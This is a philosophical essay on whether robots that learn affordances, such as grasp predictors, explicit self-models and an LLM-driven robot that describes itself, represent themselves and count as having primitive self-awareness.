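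Teller (2011), in *Robots, Action, and the "Essential Indexical"*, used imaginary robots to argue that an agent can act on information about itself without any indexical. His robots have different colours and move about a grid with mirrors on all sides, so each can see every robot, including itself. A message board displays orders such as "Red robot: move to B5." In one version, each robot has a memory slot containing the name of its colour, and obeys an order only if the two colours match. In another version it has no such slot. It stamps its feet, looks to see what colour the stamping robot is, and obeys if that is the colour in the order. (Only one robot moves at a time.)

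The board can also announce that the red robot is trailing sugar from a torn bag. The red robot then patches its bag and the others carry on. Perry's shopper had to think "I am making a mess", but the red robot needs only a third-person message and the right connections between its parts. Teller wanted to show that Perry's example doesn't prove that acting requires an indexical. He didn't claim that people work like these robots.

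Anderson and Perlis, in *The roots of self-awareness*, imagined a robot called JP-B4 that is leaking oil. Its program sends it to the repair shop if it believes that JP-B4 is leaking, and makes it find, grab and tow any other robot that leaks. If the belief "I am leaking oil" got into its memory, it would go looking for a robot called "I". They concluded that a token represents the robot to itself because of the token's role. The robot must use the token to represent something, the token must in fact represent that robot, and any action the robot aims at what the token represents must actually be directed at itself.

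Other work is further from affordances. *Taking embodiment seriously* (1994) proposed using ideas from robotics to specify nonconceptual content, because ordinary sentences do this badly. In *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015) claimed that a program's actions and surroundings can have first-person meanings for it, but left their conscious side for later work. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) investigates whether agents that have to describe themselves in very short messages develop signals that work like "I". A listener needs to know who sent such a signal, but a grasp predictor normally serves one robot, so there is usually no need to work out which robot its output concerns.

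None of these authors considered a network that has learned what its robot's gripper can hold, so applying their ideas to such networks goes beyond what they wrote, as do the copying test and the verdicts on particular systems below.

### When do we need content to explain behaviour?

In *The Paradox of Self-Consciousness*, Bermúdez held that we should credit a creature with representations only when a fixed, lawlike link between what it senses and what it does can't explain its behaviour. A herring gull chick pecks at the red spot on its parent's bill, and will also peck at a stick with red marks. Once we know about this link between red marks and pecking, it doesn't help to add that the chick represents the spot as a source of food. Bermúdez and Macpherson, in *Nonconceptual Content and the Nature of Perceptual Experience*, add that when we explain behaviour by content, we credit the creature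 with the capacity to reason about how best to satisfy its desires, given its information about its surroundings.

A simple thermostat fails this condition. Its metal strip bends as the room cools, switching on the heating at, say, 19 degrees. We can explain everything it does without claiming that the strip represents the room as cold.

A grasp predictor is harder to judge. Once trained, Baxter's network produces the same 18 numbers whenever it receives the same image, so in one sense its link between input and output is as fixed as the thermostat's. But if that were enough to rule out content, people might not have any either, since physical laws may connect everything that reaches our senses with what we do. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett recalls a similar worry from Donald Davidson, who took him to imply that a thing could cease to qualify for folk-psychological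 explanation if we discovered a single mechanism behind all its responses.

A more sensible test seems to be whether we can state the link between stimulus and response in terms of what the creature senses. We can for the chick, because red marks produce pecking. For Baxter we'd have to write out the whole network, since the images in which a handle looks graspable share no simple pattern of pixels. We can predict where the gripper will go much more easily by saying that the network rates handles as graspable.

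Even so, Baxter uses its estimates only to choose which grasps to try. SayCan fits Bermúdez's condition better, because the same estimate contributes to different behaviour depending on the goal. Its estimate that the arm can pick up the sponge leads it to fetch the sponge when somebody has spilled coffee, but not when somebody asks for an apple.

Aguilera argues in a PhD thesis that Bermúdez's criteria also fit artefacts that we have no good reason to credit with minds. This is a serious objection if the criteria are meant to identify what has a mind, but it matters less here because a state might have content without belonging to a mind.

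Complex behaviour doesn't guarantee content either. In *The hard problem of content and why we should solve it*, Neumann (2023) cites Rodney Brooks's robot Herbert, which collected empty drinks cans from offices, as proof that a machine can behave in complex ways without any inner representation of the world. She says the same of Baxter when it is used as a factory robot. But Pinto and Gupta gave Baxter a network that scores grasps, and those scores are the states that might have content.

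### What is the estimate for?

Teleosemantic theories hold that a state's content depends on what the state is for. According to Millikan's *Explanation in Biopsychology*, psychology classifies states by their function, and a state's function depends on evolutionary history, not on what the state currently tends to do. A diseased heart is still for pumping blood, even if it no longer pumps any. Similarly, a representation can have the function of matching the world and fail to match it. Machines didn't evolve, but *Is there a future for AI without representation?* notes that things made for a purpose can also have the relevant kind of function.

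On this account even the thermostat has a little content. The strip is supposed to bend when the room falls below 19 degrees, and the bend is supposed to turn on the heating. Millikan would compare this to the beaver's tail splash, which both describes a situation and directs a response. The bend means something like "colder than 19, heating on". If someone puts a lamp under the thermostat, the strip stays straight in a cold room, and we can count that as a mistake.

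The grasp predictor gets its function from training as well as design. The training program repeatedly adjusted the network to bring its estimates closer to the results of real attempts, somewhat as natural selection preserves helpful traits. An output of 0.9 describes a grasp as likely to succeed and, if no other grasp scores higher, directs the robot to try it. The description is correct if about nine in ten such attempts would work. One failed attempt doesn't show that the description was wrong, but an output of 0.9 for a grasp that can never work is a mistake.

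### Do the designers supply the meaning?

Many people would object that these outputs mean something only to us. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* points out that a symbol represents something *for* someone, who should be a person or a group of people. A pattern of voltages stands for a 90 per cent chance of success because engineers decided to read it that way. Teller accepted something like this about his own robots. He wrote that "intentionality trickles down from designers", so that the words on the message board have their usual meanings only if we count the designers as part of the system.

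The objection is strong in the case of the thermostat. Engineers chose the metal, the switch and the temperature, and the strip will keep responding to temperature in the same way whatever happens in the room. Baxter's designers chose less. They counted an attempt as successful if the gripper's force readings showed something between the fingers. If they had rewarded the robot for knocking things off the table, the same network would have learned where to push. So the designers decided what the network's outputs would be about, but the robot had to learn which grasps worked.

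Defenders of the objection can reply that the robot has nothing at stake. A heron that misjudges its reach may go hungry, but Baxter just records a 0. Similarly, *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) counts a first-person representation, such as "I", as anchored only if it refers to whatever will inherit the consequences of the event it represents, so a robot doesn't meet this condition just by modelling itself. But that argument concerns conscious experience, and it is less clear why an estimate about a gripper should need consequences for the robot to be right or wrong.

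The grasp predictor's outputs can be correct or mistaken on both the teleosemantic account and the designer objection, but the two differ on what sets the standard of correctness. This difference matters when engineers move a network from one robot to another.

### Moving the weights

Suppose a robot called Wide, whose gripper opens to 140 millimetres, has learned from its own trials which objects it can close its gripper round. An engineer copies its trained weights to Narrow, an otherwise identical robot whose gripper opens to only 85 millimetres. (Yaseen and colleagues simulated grippers of these two sizes.) Each robot looks at a mug without a handle, 93 millimetres wide. Since both networks receive the same image, both give the mug a score of 0.95. Wide picks up the mug, but Narrow's gripper can't fit round it. Is Narrow's 0.95 a false prediction about Narrow, or still a true one about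 Wide?

If an output is about whatever caused its training labels, Narrow's 0.95 is true of Wide, because Wide's gripper produced all of them. Oddly, it also follows that if somebody replaces Wide's gripper with a narrow one, Wide's next 0.95 will be true of the old gripper. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* mentions that causal theories face the more general difficulty of distinguishing the causes of a correct representation from those of an incorrect one.

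Bermúdez's condition supports the opposite answer. We credit Narrow with content to explain its behaviour, and it tried to close its jaws round the mug because its network rated the mug as graspable. A truth about Wide wouldn't explain that. But the output might mean only that the mug is less than 140 millimetres wide. Then the output is true in both robots, and Narrow goes wrong in how it uses it. This description explains Narrow's behaviour just as well, and Brewer would presumably welcome it, since it locates the difference in use and not in content.

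On a teleosemantic account, a copied mechanism can still be about its new owner. Every animal inherits mechanisms that evolved in its ancestors. The desert ant inherited its step counter this way, but an ant on stilts that walks past its nest has misjudged its *own* distance from the nest. If engineers copy grasp predictors because the predictors help whichever robot uses them, then Narrow's output is likewise a mistake about Narrow.

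But Wide's history is compatible with two functions, because every object it gripped was narrower than the gripper of the robot using the network and also narrower than 140 millimetres. Wide's network has only ever worked with one gripper, so nothing in its training separated the two. The ant's history does separate the equivalent functions, because counting steps works for an ant with legs of any length, provided the length doesn't change between the way out and the way back.

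If the designers supply the meaning, whether the output is about Narrow or Wide depends on the engineer's purpose. If she copied the weights so that Narrow could clear the table, the output is a mistake about Narrow, and the mistake is partly hers. If Wide is busy elsewhere and she is using Narrow's camera and computer to find out what Wide could pick up, the output is about Wide and is true. Narrow's network would be in exactly the same state in both cases.

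Some philosophers would describe this choice in terms of centred content, which is a property the thinker ascribes to itself, such as being able to hold this mug. That content is true for Wide and false for Narrow, whereas "Wide can hold this mug" is true whichever robot has it. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024) argues that translating between centred and uncentred content is fairly easy, and suggests looking instead at the role that content plays. It adds that we usually model this role too closely on human beings. A grasp predictor's role is to help some robot choose grasps that succeed, which is a reason to prefer the centred description where failures can correct the output.

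As with the animal whose signal comes on at 75 centimetres, what the output means depends on what happens after Narrow fails. If the network's weights never change, only the engineer's purpose can settle the meaning. But if the network keeps learning, results from Narrow's own gripper correct the output, and it makes sense to treat the original 0.95 as a mistake about Narrow.

Even then, Narrow doesn't have to work out which robot the output concerns, though the engineer does. If she sees 0.95 on two screens, she has to check which robot each number came from to know which gripper it is about. Millikan imagined that everybody might use the same inner name for themselves. A god who read people's minds would have to note whose mind the name was in, so the name would be indexical for the god but not for the people, who would never have to check.

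### Five kinds of system

The copying test gives different results for the systems that roboticists build. The variation test, which checks whether a system must track changes in its body, is also useful.

| Kind of system | After copying to a robot with a different body | Does it refer to the robot? |
|---|---|---|
| Map learned from human labels | Still right or wrong about human hands | No |
| Predictor trained on the robot's own trials | Mistaken about the new robot if it keeps learning, otherwise unclear | At most self-relative |
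| Explicit self-model | Mistaken about the new robot until it relearns | Yes, to its body |
| Network with a descriptor | Right or wrong about whatever body the descriptor describes | To a kind of body, but not as its own |
| Controller that infers its body | Mistaken about the new robot, but only briefly | Self-relative, the clearest case |

An affordance map learned from human labels marks the outside of the 93-millimetre mug "wrap-grasp" in either robot. The label is correct about a human hand, and it is also correct about Wide, but only because Wide's gripper happens to be big enough. Trials can change what such labels are about. When Yaseen and colleagues simulated the narrow gripper, the points on a mug where every attempt failed became "background". The new label is false about what a hand can grasp but true about what the narrow gripper can grasp, and the researchers tested the gripper.

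A predictor trained on a robot's own trials has no part that represents the gripper, and it doesn't need one as long as the gripper stays the same. The bin-picking robot's records describe its past attempts and, separately, direct its choice of grasp. If an engineer copies them to an arm with a smaller gripper, a record of a hundred successes in a hundred attempts at a grasp is still true of the first arm, but the ranking that puts that grasp first is wrong about the second. The second arm's failures will gradually correct the ranking. A robot with records like these is self-relative in Smith's sense, while a frozen predictor is self-relative only if its designers intend it to be.

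Explicit self-models do have parts that stand for the body. If we moved the self-model of Bongard and colleagues' four-legged robot to a twin with one shorter leg, the model would have the wrong length for that leg. The twin would tilt differently than predicted, and the program would revise the length. So the model refers to the body of whatever robot it is in. This doesn't show that the model represents the body as *mine*, because it has no way to represent anyone else's. A reachability map that nobody updates is no better than a frozen predictor in this respect, even though it describes the arm in much more detail.

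### Why a descriptor doesn't mark the body as the robot's own

A network that has learned to use its descriptor accepts or rejects the mug according to the number someone has entered, regardless of the robot's actual gripper. If we copy the network from Wide to Narrow without changing the number, its output still applies to a robot with Wide's gripper. The network can also run on a computer that isn't part of a robot.

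The 21 numbers don't single out one robot, since any robot with the same arm and gripper would have the same numbers. Adding a serial number would fix that, but the network still wouldn't treat the robot with that serial number as itself. Similarly, Perry's shopper could describe the man in the mirror in enough detail to pick out only himself, and still push his cart faster to catch him. Putting the word "I" in the descriptor wouldn't help either, as JP-B4's search for a robot called I shows.

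One could reply that the number's position marks it as this robot's own. Whatever number is in that position controls how this robot uses its jaws, just as the colour in a robot's memory slot determines which orders it obeys in Teller's first version. This is partly right, but the marking then depends on the connections between the descriptor and the motors, not on the descriptor itself. If an engineer disconnects the motors and types in another robot's numbers to find out what that robot could pick up, the network will process them in exactly the same way.

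The position also doesn't guarantee that the number is correct. Suppose somebody repaints Teller's red robot green but doesn't change the word in its slot. The robot will ignore orders addressed to the green robot. A robot that stamps its feet and looks would notice its new colour and obey. Supplying a descriptor is like filling in the slot, and inferring the body from movement is like stamping and looking.

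A controller that infers its body's properties can therefore correct itself after being copied to another body. Suppose an engineer copies a controller from a 1-kilogram drone to one that weighs 1.5 kilograms. Its commands are too weak at first, and the new drone sinks. The controller estimates the new mass from this movement, as it would after picking up a parcel, and so corrects its original estimate, which was wrong about the new drone.

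The new mass estimate could be wrong, for instance because of worn propellers, but it could hardly be about another drone's mass as long as the controller's readings come from the drone it is flying. This looks like immunity to error through misidentification, but Musholt's explanation fits it well. The estimate can't pick out the wrong drone because no part of it picks out a drone. Its correctness depends on which drone's mass it is, and that is enough for self-relativity.

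If a robot shared such states with other robots, it would need to represent whose body is whose. Anderson and Perlis describe a rescue team whose robots can read one another's perceptions and beliefs. JP-B4 believes that a train is rushing towards it, while KQ-C5 believes that it must stay still to avoid a tiger. If the robots mix up these beliefs, JP-B4 may stay on the track and KQ-C5 may run. Wide and Narrow would have the same problem if they pooled their grasp estimates. Narrow would need to tag each "graspable" with the robot it came from, and its jaws would have to respond only to those with Narrow's tag.

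## Is representing affordances enough for primitive self-awareness?

Primitive self-awareness is awareness of oneself that requires neither language nor a concept of the self. Narrow can choose grasps for its own gripper without a tag that marks the gripper as its own. Some psychologists would say that a creature in this position already has primitive self-awareness, because it perceives what *it* can do. Others think it has only the materials for self-awareness.

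"Awareness" here can mean either that a creature represents itself as itself and uses that representation, or that it consciously experiences itself. A robot might represent itself without experiencing anything. Our question is about representation, but some of the arguments, and many of the measures that psychologists have proposed, concern experience.

### The ecological self

Gibson's claim that we co-perceive ourselves with the world depends on the same light carrying information about both. *The optical information for self* (2026), a commentary on his book, uses the nose as an example. When you move your head, near things shift across your view more than distant ones, and your nose shifts most because nothing is closer to your eye. Your nose gives you the starting point for a scale of distances that runs from you out into the world.

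In *The self perceived*, the psychologist Ulric Neisser credited Gibson as the first theorist to insist that we can't perceive our surroundings without perceiving ourselves. *Five kinds of self‐knowledge* (1988) made this idea part of a larger theory. Neisser used the term "ecological self" for the self as we directly perceive it in relation to our physical surroundings. A woman walking towards a gap perceives that she is here, is moving forward and will fit. Neisser distinguished this self from the interpersonal self, which we perceive in emotional exchanges with other people; the extended self, which depends on memory and anticipation; and the private and conceptual selves. So someone who remembered nothing and had never met another person could still have an ecological self.

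Merely receiving the information can't be enough. A camera on a trolley receives light that specifies how high it is and which way it is moving, but nothing in the camera uses this. Şahin and colleagues' wheeled robot did use similar information, and its judgements about gaps fitted its own width. If using such information in this way is enough for an ecological self, the robot had one. A defender of the ecological self could accept this, but then the term would add little to the claim that the robot was sensitive to its own body.

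Brinck (2000), in *On José Luis Bermúdez’ The Paradox of Self-Consciousness*, raises a related problem for deriving first-person content from Gibson's theory. Gibson held that someone who misperceives has picked up the wrong affordance. A man who walks into a glass door has failed to fit his movements to his surroundings, but on Gibson's account he hasn't formed an incorrect representation of a doorway, because perceiving doesn't involve forming representations. Bermúdez therefore can't use Gibson's theory to determine what content a perception has.

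The best reply is to keep what Gibson discovered about information and drop his view that perceivers don't need representations. The light may allow a woman to represent a gap as wide enough *for her*. But we need a separate argument that she does represent it that way, and Bermúdez's argument from the direct link between perception and action depends on his disputed third premise.

In *Ecological Perception and the Notion of a Nonconceptual Point of View*, Bermúdez argues that Gibson's account is "not itself sufficient for self-awareness, even of a primitive form". He can still hold that seeing a mug as graspable has first-person content, if self-awareness requires more than being in a state with such content.

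### What Bermúdez adds

One thing he adds is a point of view on the world, which Brinck describes as a representation of the environment that a creature builds over time as it finds its way around. The creature has to recognise places consciously and remember them explicitly.

Suppose a bear eats berries from a bush in August and comes back in November. If it responds only to affordances, there is nothing in the bare bush for it to respond to. If it also recognises the place, it can register that the bush is the same but the berries have gone. When it walks behind a rock and loses sight of the bush, it can register that only its own position has changed. A creature that can tell a change in its surroundings from a change in its own position has started to separate itself from the world. According to Brinck, Bermúdez thinks creatures learn to do this by working out how affordances are related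 in space, until they can distinguish an affordance from its location.

Proprioception contributes to the distinction between self and world too, because it makes a creature aware of its body as bounded and responsive to its will. But Bermúdez thinks that to be aware of itself as a *psychological* subject, a creature must contrast itself with other subjects. An infant has to grasp, without concepts, what it is to perceive, to act and to react emotionally to others. His evidence is that infants attend to a toy together with an adult, join in shared activities, and adjust their behaviour to an adult's emotional reactions. Brinck objects that researchers disagree about how to interpret such behaviour, and that we could explain some of it without representations. For example, a baby who backs away from a strange toy after looking at her father's worried face may simply have learned that such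 faces go with unpleasant events.

Many robots already have something like a point of view. Simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) software, which even some vacuum cleaners use, maps a building while estimating the robot's position on the map. When the robot returns to a corner it has seen before, the software uses this to correct both the map and the estimate. A vacuum cleaner's map has to include the machine's position, because that keeps changing. But since the software tracks only one vacuum cleaner, it needn't mark the position as belonging to any particular machine, just as the Z-landers needn't say where it is 12 degrees.

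Bermúdez could exclude the vacuum cleaner on the grounds that it doesn't recognise places consciously. Without that requirement, it may have a point of view. But if having a point of view depends partly on conscious experience, we can't establish that a robot has one just by finding out what it represents. Campbell would say that even a conscious animal can use such a map without thinking of itself, since he thought a practical grasp of space was enough.

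### Having a perspective and representing it

Musholt (2013), in *A Philosophical Perspective on the Relation between Cortical Midline Structures*, distinguishes being a self from being aware of being one. She defines a self as a subject of conscious experience with a particular point of view on the world. Being aware of being a self means representing that point of view as one's own, which she thinks requires concepts. A creature could therefore have rich experiences of gaps, berries and predators, always from its own point of view, without any self-awareness in her sense. In *Self-consciousness and nonconceptual content*, she argues that theories of nonconceptual self-representation only partly explain how we come to think "I"-thoughts.

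The missing part involves other people. Suppose a girl hides behind an armchair from her brother, who will soon be standing in the doorway. If she represents only what is visible, and not who can see it, she can't work out that her foot is visible from the doorway even though she can't see it herself. To hide well, she has to distinguish what *she* can see from what *he* can see, so she needs a representation of herself. Musholt notes that this ability also lets people deceive one another and share intentions. She regards self-consciousness and the understanding of others as two aspects of the same thing.

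Like the woman who judges "I can reach that cup", the girl only makes explicit that what she perceives concerns her. She doesn't need a new source of information about herself to do this.

Brain-imaging studies have found that some of the same areas are active when people think about their own mental states and when they think about other people's. This fits Musholt's account but is weak evidence for it, since two abilities can use the same area without one depending on the other.

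Her account may seem circular, because the girl can't compare her view with her brother's unless she already represents her own. But in her book *Thinking about Oneself*, Musholt describes the transition from implicit to explicit self-representation as gradual. Like the father with the soup, the girl could at first leave her own view unmarked, and mark it only when she had to compare it with her brother's. This doesn't explain how she comes to mark it, but it removes the impression that she must have marked it from the start.

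Brinck reports a remark by Bermúdez which suggests that the child's own past might supply the contrast, without other people. He says that someone could learn that words for mental states apply generally by applying them to herself at different times. Suppose a boy couldn't reach a shelf last summer but can reach it now. He can represent this as *Reachable*(*shelf*, *t*), which is false for last summer and true for today. Since the person stays the same, he still doesn't need anything that stands for him. Even to work out whether somebody lowered the shelf or his arm has grown, he needs to represent only his arm, not whose arm it is.

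The ball flying towards you and the rotating drum are harder for Musholt to explain, because they seem to include the perceiver in the content of the experience without contrasting her with anyone else. But Mitchell is discussing conscious visual experience, and he holds that a difference in its content should make a difference to what the experience is like. We therefore can't apply his argument to a robot unless we assume that the robot has experiences.

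### De sá Pereira's dilemma

Musholt thinks that perceiving affordances is only a precondition for self-awareness. An argument in de Sá Pereira (2016), *Self-Concernment without Self-Reference*, leads to the stronger conclusion that we have no good reason to believe in any nonconceptual self-consciousness.

The argument relies on Gareth Evans's Generality Constraint, which requires that concepts recombine freely. Someone who has a concept of *a* and can think that *a* is *F* must also be able to think that *a* is *G*, for any property *G* she has a concept of. Suppose a child can think about herself, her mother and the dog, and about being hungry, cold, wet and asleep. If these are all concepts, she can think all 12 combinations, including that the dog is cold and that she herself is wet. If she can think of the dog as wet but could never think of herself as wet, then whatever stands for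 her isn't yet a concept.

De Sá Pereira thinks that only evidence can settle whether an animal that runs from an approaching predator represents itself, but that either answer counts against nonconceptual self-consciousness. If the animal's behaviour convinces us that it represents "that predator is coming towards me", the same behaviour should convince us that it also represents "I am in danger" and "I must run". Its representation of itself then combines with several others, which makes that representation a primitive self-*concept*. If the behaviour doesn't convince us, the simplest explanation is that the animal represents "that predator is coming towards *x*" without representing itself. Nothing fills the place of *x*, and the content is true or false of whichever animal is in that state.

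On the second alternative, the animal's state concerns the animal but doesn't refer to it, even implicitly. De sá Pereira complains that Perry and Musholt waver on this point. Perry sometimes wrote that the statement "It is raining" is *about* Z-land as a whole, although no part of it stands for Z-land. De sá Pereira denies this, because people who have never left Z-land can't tell it apart from other countries. He imagines that anthropologists arrive and give them mobile phones. To tell somebody abroad about the weather, they now have to say where it is raining. Similarly, the animal would have to represent its own viewpoint if a companion without glasses asked it whether a predator was coming. (It would need to be a talking animal.)

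Christopher Peacocke suggested a middle way, in which a creature without a self-concept might keep something like a file on itself. If one state represents a pond to the creature's left and another represents the creature as running straight ahead, both go into the file, and the creature can combine them without consciously drawing an inference. De Sá Pereira answers that a thirsty animal that runs to a pond does seem to have drawn an inference, from its thirst and the position of the pond.

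That seems too quick. Thirst could make the pond attractive without the animal representing "I am thirsty", just as a low battery can send a robot to its charger. And even if we grant the animal the thoughts that de Sá Pereira lists, they all concern its own needs and movements, and the Generality Constraint requires much more. An animal that can recognise another animal as old or lame must also be able to represent *itself* as old or lame. Evidence that it combines a self-representation with three or four properties isn't evidence that it can do so with every property it can represent. So there could be creatures whose self-representation combines with some properties but not others, and the dilemma leaves out these intermediate cases.

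De sá Pereira could call such a representation a partial concept, which would make the disagreement mostly about the word "concept". But his argument is still useful for robots. A grasp predictor's score for a mug contains nothing that could combine with "is damaged" or "is in the kitchen" to represent the *robot* as damaged or in the kitchen. KnowBody comes a little closer to having such a component, because it uses the same measurement of its fingers whether pushing an apple or writing a digit.

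### Agency and ownership

Roboticists who study self-awareness usually aim for what the philosopher Shaun Gallagher calls the minimal self, the consciousness of oneself as an immediate subject of experience. It includes a sense of agency, that I am causing an action, and a sense of ownership, that I am the one undergoing an experience or, in the case of the body, that an arm or a leg is mine. If somebody pushes your arm, you feel that your arm moved but not that you moved it, so you have a sense of ownership without a sense of agency.

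Learning affordances doesn't require either. If a person had put a mug between Baxter's fingers, Baxter would have recorded a successful grasp, because it couldn't distinguish its own actions from somebody else's.

*An interdisciplinary overview of developmental indices and behavioral measures* (Georgie, Schillaci and Hafner, 2019) reviews ways to test for agency and ownership, one of which concerns self-touch. Babies turn their heads towards a touch on the cheek, and in one study newborns did this almost three times as often when somebody else touched them as when their own hand did. They apparently distinguish a single touch from the double touch of their hand meeting their face. Researchers have trained the humanoid robot iCub to form a map of its artificial skin, but people touched the robot to produce the data. Georgie and colleagues think that robots should produce such data by touching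 themselves.

Two other measures concern agency. In intentional binding, people perceive a voluntary movement as later than it was and its effect as earlier. This doesn't happen when magnetic stimulation of the brain causes the movement. In sensory attenuation, people perceive the effects of their own actions as weaker. Blakemore and colleagues had participants use their left hand to move one robot, which made a second robot stroke their right hand. The stroke tickled more when the experimenters delayed it or changed its path, presumably because it no longer matched what the participants' brains predicted.

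Robots can also learn to tell their own movements from others. Lang, Schillaci and Hafner trained a network to predict what a humanoid robot's camera would see when the robot moved its arm. The predictions were less accurate when a person moved in front of the robot than when the robot made the same movements itself, and the robot could use this difference to tell the two apart. It could also subtract its predicted arm from the image to keep track of an object hidden behind the arm. In earlier work by Michel and colleagues, a humanoid robot learned the usual delay between a command to its arm and visible movement, and used this delay to distinguish its arm from other moving things.

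The best-known measure of ownership is the rubber hand illusion. An experimenter strokes a person's hidden hand and a visible rubber hand at the same time. After a while, many people feel that the rubber hand is theirs, and when asked where their real hand is, they point closer to the rubber one. Hinz and colleagues found a similar drift in a robot arm with touch sensors and a camera.

A simple calculation can produce a drift like this. Suppose a robot's joint sensors place its hand at 0 centimetres, while its camera sees a dummy hand at 15. If the robot treats both as readings of its hand's position and gives four times as much weight to the joint sensors, it will estimate the position as 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 15 = 3 centimetres. The estimate has drifted towards the dummy without the robot representing either hand as its own. (Hinz and colleagues used a more complicated method, in which the robot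 adjusts its estimate to reduce the errors in its predictions.) Even in people, the drift didn't correlate with how strongly they reported the illusion, so Georgie and colleagues doubt that it is a good measure of ownership.

They also acknowledge that nobody can ask these robots how an action feels. The minimal self is by definition conscious experience, whereas the tests measure behaviour or internal states that an experimenter has to interpret. A robot that passes them may be able to tell its own movements from other people's, which is an advance on Baxter, but it doesn't follow that the robot has a *sense* of agency.

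### A robot that describes itself

A robot with a language model can answer questions about itself. In *Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model–Driven Robots*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a model could work out what kind of body it was in. They connected Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model that accepts text and images, to a small robot on wheels. The model received camera images, the robot's position, speed and acceleration, and the distance to the nearest obstacle in each of eight directions. The instructions avoided technical words such as "sensor" and left out the fact that the model was in a robot. Each time new data arrived, the model had to describe what it was, its size, how it moved and its surroundings. It also received a summary of its earlier answers.

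A second copy of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the answers from 0 to 5. The model's first answer was that it was a "static sensing unit", which scored 0. It soon settled on descriptions of a mobile indoor robot, which scored around 4. Over 657 observations, it averaged 3.27 for what it was, 3.14 for its size, 3.37 for its movement and 2.59 for its surroundings. (The published figures don't quite fit together. The run lasted three and a half minutes with one sample a second, which would give only 210 observations.)

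The researchers then removed one source of information at a time. Without the summary of earlier answers, the scores fluctuated between 0 and 5, especially for movement. Without the camera, the average score for identifying what it was fell to 1.66, and the model often identified itself as a hovering inspection drone. Removing any of the other sensors made little difference.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that the system developed self-recognition from its own sensorimotor experience. One objection is that the model could have inferred that it was a machine from its training text, which included material about robots, and from its instructions, which listed its inputs as distances to obstacles, accelerations and exact positions. The researchers partly concede this. Their statistical analysis suggested that how the model identified itself shaped how it described its movement, rather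 than the reverse, and they attribute this to the model's prior knowledge.

The model drew its answers partly from the data, not only from its training text, because they improved as data came in and got worse when the camera was off. But a woman at home with a printout of the same images and numbers could also have concluded that they came from a small robot in a gym, without recognising herself. To test whether the word "you" in the instructions mattered, the researchers could have asked another copy of the model to describe "the thing that produced these data". If its answers were just as good, the experiment would have tested how well the model recognises robots.

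Recognising what kind of thing one is also differs from recognising oneself. To get a full score for identity, the model had to name the exact make of robot, a Mecabot Pro, but it could have done this without knowing which Mecabot Pro it was in. Similarly, Perry's amnesiac in the library knows that he is a human being but not which one he is.

The most serious problem is that the language model's answers had no effect on where the robot went, because SLAM software steered it. The model's average estimate of the robot's width was 34 centimetres, when the true width was 58. A robot that relied on this estimate would get stuck in a 45-centimetre gap, but the error put this one in no danger. Şahin and colleagues' robot couldn't have described itself at all, yet it was much better at judging gaps.

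### What would a robot with primitive self-awareness do differently?

A robot that only exploits facts about itself never has to work out whether its information is about itself, because sources such as its joint sensors always are. A robot with primitive self-awareness should also be able to use information that *might* have been about something else, once it has worked out that the information is about itself, and we can test for this ability.

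Suppose a robot fails to lift three crates that it lifted yesterday. If it attributes the failure to the crates, it should still try a fourth crate that weighed the same yesterday. If it attributes the failure to its arm, it should leave the fourth crate alone and also expect trouble with a heavy door. If it leaves the fourth crate alone but goes back to it after seeing that rain has soaked only the other three, it is distinguishing changes in the world from changes in itself, as Bermúdez requires. The drone that estimates its parcel's weight from its own flight would fail a test like this, because it mistakes the effect of worn propellers for extra weight.

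Musholt would also want the robot to distinguish itself from others. To test this, an experimenter could place the robot in front of a screen that shows two identical arms, one of which is its own. While the power is off, the experimenter attaches a stick to one arm, too light for the joint sensors to register. When the power comes back on, the robot can move and see which arm on the screen moves with it, as Michel and colleagues' robot could. If the stick is on its own arm, the robot should reach for a cup that was previously too far away. Otherwise, it should leave the cup alone and perhaps pass the job to the other robot. A robot that only exploits facts about itself would ignore the stick until its own movements went wrong.

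An engineer could program a robot specially to pass this test, much as Teller's robots stamp their feet to find out their colour. So the robot would have to cope with changes nobody had prepared it for, such as a missing finger or a bag caught on its elbow, and take them into account in several different actions. This requirement is a weaker version of Evans's. A robot that could apply to itself everything it could represent about other robots would have a self-concept by de sá Pereira's standard. One that could do this for reach, width and damage, but little else, would be a good candidate for primitive self-awareness, whether or not it experienced anything.

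Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' robot could take a similar test, in which someone straps a wide board across it and lets it see itself in a mirror next to another robot of the same make. To pass, the robot would have to stop driving into gaps that were now too narrow for it, and carry on as before if the board was on the other robot. A report from its language model that it had become wider wouldn't be enough.
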